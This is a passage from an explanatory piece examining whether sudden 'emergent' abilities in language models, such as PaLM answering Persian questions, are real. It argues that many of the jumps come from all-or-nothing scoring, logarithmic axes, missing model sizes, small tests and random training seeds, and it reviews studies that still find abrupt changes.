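| Interlingua | Borrowed | 58.3 → 70.8 | 68.3 → 74.3 |

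According to Jeong and colleagues, performance improved steadily in languages with borrowed vocabulary, while in those with invented vocabulary it stayed low for about 16,000 tokens and then climbed steeply. The climb looks like a sudden gain in skill, but only Quenya and Klingon show it. The paper also lists a single random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, and another seed might have produced a different curve.

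The chart's horizontal axis is also logarithmic, so each doubling of the training takes up the same width. This stretches the start of training and squeezes the rest. The first 16,384 tokens are only 1/64 of the total, but they take up more than a third of the distance between the first checkpoint and the last. Suppose that a model gained 54 points, the average for these two languages out of English, at a perfectly constant rate per token. By 16,384 tokens it would have gained

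54 × 16,384 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.8 points.

On the chart, the model's score would stay almost flat and then rise sharply, even though nothing abrupt had happened. The real curves may still contain a jump, but finding it would take more closely spaced checkpoints, an ordinary axis and several random seeds.

One of the paper's examples shows the model learning in stages. Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so its speakers build most concepts out of simpler ones. Before training, the model translated "My hovercraft is full of eels" with a sentence that contained the English word "eels". After 65,536 tokens, its translation meant "my house has many eels" and still used the English "eel". By 262,144 tokens, it used the proper compounds, and its translation literally meant "my water-moving house has a rope fish".

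The small training sets for Quenya and Klingon are relevant to PaLM's Bengali. They were drawn from collections of 29,495 and 40,167 translated pairs, and Briakou and colleagues found 43,046 Bengali–English pairs in PaLM's data. That many pairs can evidently teach a model a good deal about a language with unfamiliar words. But Qwen learned from its pairs in concentrated form, while PaLM's were scattered among 780 billion tokens. The Quenya and Klingon scores may also be too high, because Jeong and colleagues do not mention preventing sentences from the same document from appearing in both the training set and the test.

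### How much a model learns from the prompt

A model can score above zero on chrF++ without knowing a language, because texts in the same alphabet share some letters by chance. The smallest model that Petty and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, never found the right words for a sentence and scored 0 BLEU, but it still scored about 11 chrF++. Gemini's scores in Kalamang without any material, 11.0 and 12.7, are close to that. The comparison is rough because the languages differ, but it suggests that Gemini knew almost no Kalamang before it received the book.

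With good materials, a model can to some extent translate a language it has never seen, and GPT-5 did so almost perfectly when the language was small and the rules were complete. Without materials, a model can rely only on resemblances to languages it knows, which help a lot with Interlingua but very little with Kalamang. If a model answers fluently in a supposedly unseen language after a short prompt, its training data most likely contained that language or a close relative.

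A short prompt can supply much of a language, but only if it contains the right words. In one test by Aycock and colleagues, a program chose five translated examples for each word in the sentence to be translated. These prompts averaged about 800 tokens, yet Gemini scored 38.9 translating into Kalamang, higher than with the whole book, and 33.4 translating into English. Pichai's prompt had two sample questions with answers, which could hardly have supplied the words for a reply about pizza toppings, so PaLM's Bengali must have come mostly from its training.

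## How scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden

The Bengali reports didn't include a series of scores, so readers could not tell from them whether the skill had arrived abruptly. A similar story about Persian is based on scores. In early 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Raskin says that developers train models on text in many languages but teach them to answer questions only in English, and that they keep making the models bigger until, "boom", one can suddenly answer questions in Persian. He adds, "No one knows why."

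### Where the Persian claim comes from

Raskin named no source, but the example almost certainly comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). One set of graphs in that paper includes two of the skills Raskin mentioned, arithmetic and answering questions in Persian. Shortly after Raskin spoke, Harris read out a sentence from the paper and credited it to Jeff Dean of Google, one of its 16 authors.

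Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. When scores for such an ability are plotted against model size or training compute, they stay near the level of guessing up to some point and then rise well above it. Two members of the team applied this definition by hand to 210 tasks in BIG-bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers. They admit that "near the level of guessing" is partly a matter of judgement.

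The Persian task is named after *ParsiNLU* (Khashabi, Cohan and colleagues, 2020), a set of Persian tests. Its multiple-choice part has about 2,400 questions on literature, mathematics and common knowledge, from sources such as school exams and employment tests. On a test with four choices per question, guessing would score about 25%. Wei and colleagues plotted the Persian scores without printing the numbers, but their text shows which models did better than guessing.

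| Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Persian questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | Near guessing |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | Near guessing |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | Near guessing |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Above guessing |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Above guessing |

The middle version of PaLM succeeded with fewer parameters than GPT-3 or Google's earlier LaMDA, and with about half of LaMDA's training compute. Size alone therefore cannot explain the result. Wei and colleagues concluded that success required both PaLM's training data and at least 62 billion parameters.

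PaLM was trained on much more non-English text than GPT-3. About 22% of PaLM's data was not English, according to *Multilingual Large Language Models and Curse of Multilinguality* (2024). That is about 170 billion tokens, compared with roughly 22 billion for GPT-3. English made up 92.65% of GPT-3's data, according to *All Languages Matter* (2023), and Arabic, which has far more speakers than Persian, made up only 0.03%.

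PaLM's training data also contained much more Persian than Bengali. Briakou and colleagues counted 8.1 million passages entirely in Persian, nearly ten times as many as in Bengali, and 79,731 Persian sentences paired with English translations. Persian ranked 13th among the 44 languages they examined. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that Persian was the main language of 0.70% of pages in a 2026 web crawl, slightly more than Arabic, so it is not rare online either.

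Raskin claimed that nobody had taught the models to answer questions in Persian and that they learned to do so abruptly, not that they had never seen the language. But the paper does not describe any training to answer questions in English either. Each pretrained model received a prompt with two worked examples. The "boom" is also based on very few models. PaLM's Persian score rose above the level of guessing somewhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and Google tested no models in that range. Much of the long flat stretch before the rise comes from other model families, trained on different data.

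If PaLM had suddenly gained a general ability in Persian, its scores on other Persian tests should have risen at the same model size. Persian reading comprehension is not on the paper's list of tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models, so it apparently required the largest PaLM. On a test of Persian idioms, models did better than guessing, but their scores did not rise consistently with model size. Scores on Hindi questions and on translating constructed languages improved smoothly.

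### Why long answers seem to come all at once

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument begins with the loss, which for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right one. In many experiments, the loss falls smoothly as models grow. As an illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model with N parameters has a loss of

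(N ÷ c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability p of getting a single token right is then

p = exp(−(N ÷ c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and that the score is exact match, so all L must be right. If errors are independent, the model succeeds with a probability of about p^L. A graded score could instead count the wrong tokens, of which there are about L(1 − p). This number falls in a straight line as p rises.

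| Probability that a token is right | Right tokens in a 10-token answer | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 77% | 60% |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model gets two more tokens right in each ten-token answer on average, but exact match rises only from about 0.1% to 3%. Exact match then rises from 11% to 60% as p goes from 0.8 to 0.95, although the model gains only one and a half tokens per answer.

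Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. A model that makes one mistake in an answer is often more likely to make another. Its mistakes are then concentrated in fewer answers, so it gets more answers entirely right than p^L predicts, and the rise is less steep.

### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on arithmetic, one of the best-known examples of an emergent ability. They had four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same answers by edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

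They also wrote more test problems to measure very low scores. Even under exact match, all the models did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts. The evidence is strong for these two tasks because the models' answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed.

Google had not given outsiders access to PaLM, so for BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues mostly had to work with published scores. They used a measure of abruptness that divides the total rise by the typical step between neighbouring model sizes:

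abruptness = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ √median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²,

where yᵢ is the score of the i-th model in order of size. The result is negative if the scores fall. Scores of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give 4, while scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 40 give 400. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scoring methods showed possible emergence on any task. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the cases used exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

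These counts are weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiment. Scoring methods that many tasks use will dominate any list, so the 92% means little unless we know how often BIG-bench uses these two. The measure of abruptness is also strict. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the criterion debatable and says it requires a total rise of 100 times the median step. Scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 40 would not qualify, although nearly all the improvement comes in the last step.

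Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created jumps in image models, for which they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when they counted only the images whose error was below a cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Models that recognised handwritten characters produced similar curves when they got credit only for labelling every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

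Chance can also produce apparent jumps. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 model families, which makes some 88,000 possible combinations. Even if researchers use only a fraction of them, a few will probably look abrupt by accident.

### Multiple-choice tests

The Persian task is multiple choice, so the model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right, and the formula p^L doesn't apply. Wei and colleagues had anticipated the scoring explanation. They accepted that exact match can hide gradual progress, but objected that many emergent tasks only require choosing an answer.

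Schaeffer and colleagues reply that choosing an answer also involves a threshold. The usual score gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. Suppose that a small model gives the right option a probability of 24%, one wrong option 28% and the other two 24% each. A larger model gives the right option 28% and the others 24% each. The score for this question goes from 0 to 1, though the probabilities have hardly changed. The Brier score, a graded alternative, adds up the squared errors over all the options:

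Brier score = Σ (yⱼ − pⱼ)²,

where pⱼ is the probability of option j, and yⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. In the example, it improves only from 0.77 to 0.69.

When Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had improved abruptly, the jumps disappeared. They could not do the same for PaLM's Persian answers, and LaMDA never learned to answer the Persian questions. It is therefore unknown whether PaLM's Persian skill would also have looked gradual under a graded score.

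The explanation may not apply to Persian, for two reasons. First, a threshold on each question does not by itself make the average score jump. A steadily improving model should cross the threshold on easier questions first, so the average jumps only if models cross it on many questions at about the same size.

Second, a Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. A model that picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75 but knows no more about the answer. Something like this may have happened with LaMDA. Wei and colleagues examined the probabilities behind three multiple-choice tasks on which it had improved abruptly. Loss fell steadily even while accuracy stayed near guessing, but it fell for right and wrong answers alike, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities.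 The losses for right and wrong answers diverged only at about the model size where accuracy rose. One of the three tasks had just 32 questions, so its results are noisy.

A leak could also have helped the larger versions of PaLM, because the exams and employment tests behind the Persian questions may be online.

### What the scoring argument proves

Public accounts of the work went further than the paper. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), quotes Schaeffer as saying that "once you investigate by changing the metrics, the mirage disappears." The article concludes that nobody needs to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The paper itself says that some published jumps appear to be mirages produced by the scoring, but that language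 models may still have other abilities that emerge abruptly.

The survey rejects the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" when tasks are scored differently, and lists tasks where improvement remains discontinuous, including translation between French and English. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also report abrupt changes under graded measures. An overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still describes the suddenness as contested.

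*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) accepts the mathematics but questions its importance, arguing that researchers must also ask what a score means for mastery of the task. A phone number in a translation is useless if one of its ten digits is wrong. For someone who needs the number, exact match is the appropriate score, and a model may become useful quite abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best score depends on what people want, and say they know of no studies of whether human judgement has such thresholds. The scoring argument is therefore stronger against claims of abrupt change inside the model than against claims of abrupt change in its usefulness. A developer who tracked a graded score could have seen at least some of the improvement coming.

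### BLEU and partial credit

Wei and colleagues had a further answer to the scoring explanation. They rescored three tasks that require written answers with every method BIG-bench offered for them, including several that give partial credit, such as BLEU. The jumps remained. But a score that gives partial credit can still rise steeply, and BLEU has a feature that can produce a false jump near zero. Its formula is

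BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Here p₁ is the share of words in the translation that also occur in the reference translation, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the corresponding shares for runs of two, three and four words. B is a penalty for translations that are too short. It is 1 if the translation is longer than the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r ÷ c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the translation.

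Because BLEU multiplies the four shares, a single zero makes the whole score zero. Suppose that a weak model matches 40% of the single words, 15% of the two-word runs and 5% of the three-word runs, but none of the four-word runs. Its BLEU score is 0. If a slightly better model matches the same shares and also 1% of the four-word runs, its score, assuming no length penalty, is

100 × (0.40 × 0.15 × 0.05 × 0.01)^(1/4) ≈ 7.4.

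Schaeffer and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a perfect three-word translation scores 0 because it contains no four-word run.

In practice, researchers usually count the matches over the whole test before multiplying, and many programs replace a zero with a small number, so scores of exactly zero are rare. Very weak translations can still bunch together near zero. The small models that Briakou and colleagues trained scored below 1 BLEU from Bengali into English, though they may have translated many words correctly. chrF averages its terms instead of multiplying them, so one zero does not make the whole score zero.

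For better translations, BLEU distorts progress much less than exact match does. If each word has a probability q of being right, independently of the others, a run of n words is right with a probability of about qⁿ. The product of BLEU's four shares, for runs of one to four words, is then q¹⁰, and its fourth root is q²·⁵. As q goes from 0.8 to 0.95, BLEU would rise from 57 to 88, while exact match on a 20-word sentence would rise from 1% to 36%. A sudden jump between two respectable BLEU scores therefore needs another explanation, such as a change in the wording of the prompt.

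### Missing model sizes and small tests

A gradual rise can look sudden if researchers test too few model sizes. Another of Wei and colleagues' examples is the general-knowledge test MMLU. DeepMind's Gopher models had 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters. The three smaller ones did no better than guessing on the test, and the largest did much better. But the largest had about 40 times as many parameters as the next one down and used about 43 times the training compute. Gopher's successor, Chinchilla, has a similar gap, from 7.1 to 70 billion parameters, with 66 times the compute.

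Suppose the true score stays at 25% up to 7 billion parameters and then rises by the same amount with every doubling, reaching 60% at 280 billion. There are a little over five doublings between those sizes, so each adds about 6.6 percentage points. Someone who tested every doubling would see a steady climb, but testing only the four Gopher models would show three flat points and then a jump of 35 percentage points.

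The size of the test matters too. With 50 questions, a model can score 0% or 2% but nothing in between. A model that answers 3% of such questions correctly in the long run will get all 50 wrong with a probability of

(1 − 0.03)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22,

or about one time in five. A score of zero on 50 questions is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. With 500 questions, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%.

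A small test could easily have created a false jump in PaLM's Bengali arithmetic scores. The smallest version solved 8 of 250 problems, or 3.2%. If Google had used only 50 of those problems, chosen at random, the model could have solved none, and the rise to 13.6% in the next version might have looked like a new skill. Multiple-choice scores are also noisy. On 50 questions with four choices, a model that guesses will usually score between 13% and 37%, so a real improvement of a few points would be hard to distinguish from chance. This noise is unlikely to explain the Persian result, because ParsiNLU has many more questions.

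### A Korean test with several steps

In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) describe a jump to which long answers, small tests and the choice of models all contribute. They wrote a program that generates questions requiring knowledge of Korean culture. Half the questions ask for a date. In one, someone says on Korea's Foundation Day in 1993 that their birthday was the day before yesterday, and the model must give the lunar date three days after that birthday. This takes five steps, including recalling the date of the holiday, subtracting two days and converting to the lunar calendar. The other half ask the model to work out someone's zodiac animal from clues such as how politely two people speak to each other. These take up to seven steps.

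Each half has 50 questions. Son and colleagues tested 20 models on them. They had one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, compare the answers with a worked solution and identify the step where each incorrect answer went wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the best model in each of several families.

| Model | Zodiac animals | Dates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 56 | 34 | 45 |
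| GPT-4o | 32 | 28 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 | 32 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 34 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 2 | 0 | 1 |

According to Son and colleagues, models trained with less than 2 × 10²⁵ operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. The exact threshold is doubtful. They place the jump between EXAONE 3.5 32B and Qwen2.5 14B. By the usual estimate of training compute, which they also use, a model with 14 billion parameters would reach the threshold only after

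2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or 240 trillion, about 300 times as many as PaLM's training data contained. Their graph may still show a jump, but it probably lies at a much lower level of compute.

To find out what caused the jump, Son and colleagues looked at each step of the solutions separately. They left out the five best models, fitted a straight line to the scores of the rest, and used it to predict how the best ones would do. The predictions were accurate for every step except the last, where the best models did much better than predicted. In the last step of the zodiac questions, the model divides a birth year by 12 and finds the animal that matches the remainder. Large models can already do this simple arithmetic, so the researchers suggest that the jump comes from errors accumulating over the earlier steps.

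The same math applies to steps as to tokens. If a model gets each of seven steps right with probability s, it gets the whole answer right with probability s⁷. On the zodiac questions, EXAONE's score of 2% would correspond to a success rate of 57% per step, GPT-4o's 32% would correspond to 85%, and o1's 56% would correspond to 92%. The large gap between the worst and best final scores could therefore come from a much smaller gap in how reliably the models handle each step.

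The researchers did not test this interpretation directly, and it fits their results imperfectly. Errors should accumulate gradually, so the scores for the sixth step should already curve upwards almost as much as those for the seventh. At 85% per step, a model would get through six steps 38% of the time and seven steps 32% of the time. The straight line may have failed at the last step for a simpler reason. If nearly all the weaker models score about zero there, the line is almost flat and will predict a score near zero for any model, however good.

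The small number of questions makes it hard to choose between these explanations. EXAONE's 2% on the zodiac questions is a single correct answer, and its true rate on the date questions could be several per cent even though it scored zero. GPT-4o may also have misjudged where some answers went wrong, including its own. Son and colleagues expect that breaking the questions into smaller steps would show steady improvement throughout. Researchers could also give the weaker models the correct result of every step but the last. If those models can then do the division, the low final scores came from earlier errors.

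## Improvements that stay abrupt under a graded score

Some improvements look abrupt even when researchers measure the probability of the right answer, so an all-or-nothing score cannot explain the abruptness. A skill can appear abruptly between two checkpoints of one model during training, or between a smaller finished model and a larger one. Raskin's Persian story is about model size, but most of the careful measurements are about changes during training.

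### A threshold in the training loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a paper from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, plots test scores against pretraining loss, which falls with both model size and training time. It uses loss because a small model trained for a long time can match a larger one trained briefly.

They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, four-fifths of them English and the rest Chinese. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on twelve benchmarks, six in English and six in Chinese. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, all three models did no better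 than guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically assigns the right token a probability of e^(−2.2), or about 11%.

Models of different sizes scored about the same when their losses were equal. The researchers also trained 28 models with at most 6 billion parameters on no more than 500 billion tokens, and these stayed close to guessing on the four tests. A model with 6 billion parameters therefore failed after 250 billion tokens but succeeded with longer training. The researchers summarise the pattern as

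score above guessing = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. With a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly L∞ + (N₀ ÷ N)^α, where L∞ is the lowest loss that larger models can approach and N₀ and α are constants. A model then reaches the threshold when

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

A threshold in loss would thus appear as a threshold in model size, and longer training would move it to smaller models.

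The researchers also used graded scores for the two exams. The probability of the right option stayed flat, then rose at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score for giving every option equal probability. The researchers suspect a similar problem in the Brier scores that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to smooth out LaMDA's jumps. If those scores were averages over the options, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing.

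This is good evidence that improvement started late, but not that it was abrupt, because scores climbed gradually once the loss had passed the threshold. The graded scores cover only the two exams, since the arithmetic tests used exact match. The figure of 2.2 doesn't apply to other models, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in toy models, which acquired a skill at nearly the same loss whatever their size, except for the smallest model in one case.

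### What the models learned at the threshold

A model that scores 25% on MMLU may still know some of the answers. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to ask a question such as what the Earth's core is mainly made of. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz beside the letters A to D, and the model must predict "B". In the cloze form, the prompt contains only the question, and software compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answers themselves. The cloze form is closer to ordinary text prediction, and smaller models need it to show what they know.

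In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens. The models averaged 25.9% on the multiple-choice form of MMLU and 37.5% on the cloze form, where scores had risen steadily during training. The researchers then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. Its multiple-choice score jumped at about 800 billion tokens, under both accuracy and a graded score, and stayed above its cloze score from then on.

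The scoring rule therefore did not produce the jump. The model seems to have learned to connect an answer with its letter, and probably did not suddenly gain knowledge. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) also found that the form of a question matters. The model it examined could complete sentences about facts after 70,000 training steps, but it needed 99,000 for multiple-choice questions and 868,000 for negated ones.

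The same explanation can apply to thresholds in model size. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning them on tasks similar to the benchmarks. The fine-tuning data consisted of about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. With more fine-tuning, scores rose less abruptly with model size, and much smaller models began to do better than guessing.

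Before this extra training on similar tasks, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones with the same training compute by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Afterwards, the gap was about half a point on both. The newer models' pretraining had apparently already included such tasks, which is a reason to doubt claims that a skill arose without being taught.

The MMLU result is more convincing than the one for GSM8K. Practice on other tests can teach a model little of the law and history in MMLU, but hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples may well teach it mathematics. The Zhipu models also improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with prompts much like MMLU's, which is some evidence against the format explanation. The researchers think MMLU has a threshold because it is harder.

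The Persian questions are multiple choice too, so PaLM's improvement may come partly from handling that format better. Google could check this by giving all three sizes of PaLM the same questions in cloze form.

### Identical training runs with different results

Developers usually train only one large model of each size. That model's skills may depend partly on luck, because training starts from random parameters and uses the text in random order. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned to add longer numbers and a group that had not. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size, but the most common score jumped.

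Suppose that a model scores 90% if it learns a skill and 5% if it does not, and that larger models are more likely to learn it.

| Parameters | Chance of learning | Average score over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 billion | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 8 billion | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

A developer who trains one model of each size doesn't see the averages. The four scores have a 71% chance of showing a single leap from 5% to 90%, most often between 2 and 4 billion parameters, and a 25% chance of showing a larger model without a skill that a smaller one has. Both patterns come from the same steady rise in the chance of learning.

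The models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment also fell into two groups when measured by the loss on the worst token of each answer, so the split did not depend on exact match. The smallest models never learned to add longer numbers. Successful runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers, though most runs at that size still failed.

Training large models hundreds of times was impractical, so the researchers used a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. They reset the weights of its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near zero on MMLU because they failed to answer in the required form, while others scored 25% or more. Under a graded score, the copies still fell into separate groups. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, all the copies scored around 25% or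 higher. Here too, much of the difference was in handling the format.

In another of their experiments, small models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The other rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most of the six-layer models got nearly every test sentence right, but some got nearly every one wrong because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

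Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in complete pretraining runs. They examined Pythia, a family of openly available models, using ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. The probability that a model assigned to the right digit stayed very low and then rose sharply between neighbouring checkpoints, most of which were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came at different times in different runs, but on average it came earlier in larger models. All the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but some of the smaller ones never did.

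Baherwani and colleagues traced the jumps to attention heads that had begun attending to the right earlier tokens. They copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after a jump into the checkpoint before it, and this closed most of the performance gap. This study makes the strongest case of any here for an abrupt change inside a model, because a graded score and a direct intervention both support it. But the tasks were elementary, most of the analysis used a single test item per task, and all the models were small.

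Scores on large benchmarks vary much less from run to run. Across Madaan and colleagues' ten models, which differed only in random seed, the standard deviation was about 0.2 percentage points on HellaSwag and only about 2 points on COPA, which has just 100 questions. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes and also concludes that results are largely stable, with some exceptions.

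These findings are compatible. A benchmark's total score will rise smoothly if its thousands of questions depend on many small skills and the model learns each skill abruptly but at a different time. Luck can therefore easily explain a jump on a narrow task, but it is a weaker explanation for a jump on 2,400 Persian questions, unless nearly all of them depend on one skill, such as choosing among listed answers.

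### From copying words to translating them

*Copy First, Translate Later* tracks a 1.7-billion-parameter model as it learned to translate. Half of the model's training text was English, and the rest was divided equally among French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Chinese and Japanese. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens, for a total of 200 checkpoints over 37 billion tokens. They tested each checkpoint on translating words for 100 concepts in all 72 directions between the nine languages, with five examples in the prompt.

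The model learned to copy first. After 9.5 billion tokens, it repeated words correctly 94.1% of the time and preferred grammatical sentences in more than 90% of cases in each of the six European languages. But between 7 and 15 billion tokens, when it was supposed to translate, up to 56% of its answers were copies of the given word or of a word from the examples. Sometimes it copied only the beginning of a word, as when it gave *irréparable* as the French for *irrtümlich*, German for "mistaken".

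Copying did help with words that two languages share, and the model learned to translate those first. It began to translate word pairs with no tokens in common, such as words in different scripts, after about 11 billion tokens of training. Copying errors then declined, and overall accuracy rose gradually to 32.1% by the end of the run.

The rise was gradual even though the test gave no partial credit. Because many words consist of several tokens, this scoring should have made progress look more abrupt than it was. The total could still hide jumps on individual words or in individual directions. The starting point of 11 billion tokens is approximate, and the researchers warn that it could change with a different set of words or different training text.

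The researchers combined the middle layers of earlier checkpoints with the first and last layers of the final one to find out when the internal machinery for translation had formed. The combination translated 90% as well as the final model with middle layers from 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, and 98% as well with those from 25 billion. So the middle layers were nearly complete while the model's own translations were still improving. Much of the later progress must have come from the outer layers, which convert words into shared representations and back.

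Someone looking only at the answers would have dated the skill later than someone examining the layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, makes the general point that behaviour and internal mechanisms can change at different times, and one can change more abruptly than the other.

The study covers only one model, which was still improving when training ended. The researchers did not deliberately add parallel text, but small amounts remained in the web pages, so the results do not show that a model can learn to translate without any. They do show in detail how translation developed under roughly the conditions Pichai described for PaLM, and the model did not acquire the skill all at once.

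### How the axis changes the picture

Grammar can develop much faster. According to *Crosscoding Through Time*, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model went from about 50% to over 90% on a grammar test between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. The test checks whether the model prefers a correct verb form to an incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. The score is all-or-nothing for each pair of sentences, which could exaggerate the jump, but the model's internal vectors also changed greatly over the same period. The model learned agreement with irregular plurals by about 1 billion tokens and agreement across an intervening clause by about 4 billion.

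Whether this counts as sudden depends partly on the scale of the chart's token axis. A linear axis gives every token the same width, while a logarithmic one stretches the start of training and compresses the rest. The table shows how wide the change in grammar and the rise in translation would look on each axis if it began at 128 million tokens and ended with the run.

| Change | Tokens | Share of a linear axis | Share of a logarithmic axis |
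|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar in Pythia, run of 286 billion tokens | 128 million to 4 billion | 1% | 45% |
| Translation of words with no shared tokens, run of 37 billion | 11 billion to 37 billion | 71% | 21% |

On a linear axis, Pythia's grammar score rises almost vertically at the left edge, while translation improves over most of the chart. On a logarithmic axis, the grammar curve rises more gradually than the translation curve. A shorter run would also have made the change in grammar look more gradual on the linear axis. If the Pythia run had ended at 37 billion tokens, the change would have filled about a tenth of that axis instead of a hundredth.

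A logarithmic axis can thus make an early change look slow or steady progress look like a late surge, as may have happened for Quenya and Klingon in ConlangBench. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* used a linear axis instead and found an abrupt change when a tiny model trained on Shakespeare began to produce whole words, but the change did not appear in the loss.

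Widely spaced checkpoints can make a steady rise look sudden, just as missing model sizes can. *Crosscoding Through Time* also describes a jump in the multilingual model BLOOM's grammar scores at 6 billion tokens. The size of the jump differed between languages such as English and Arabic. The previous checkpoint the researchers studied was at 550 million tokens, more than 5 billion earlier.

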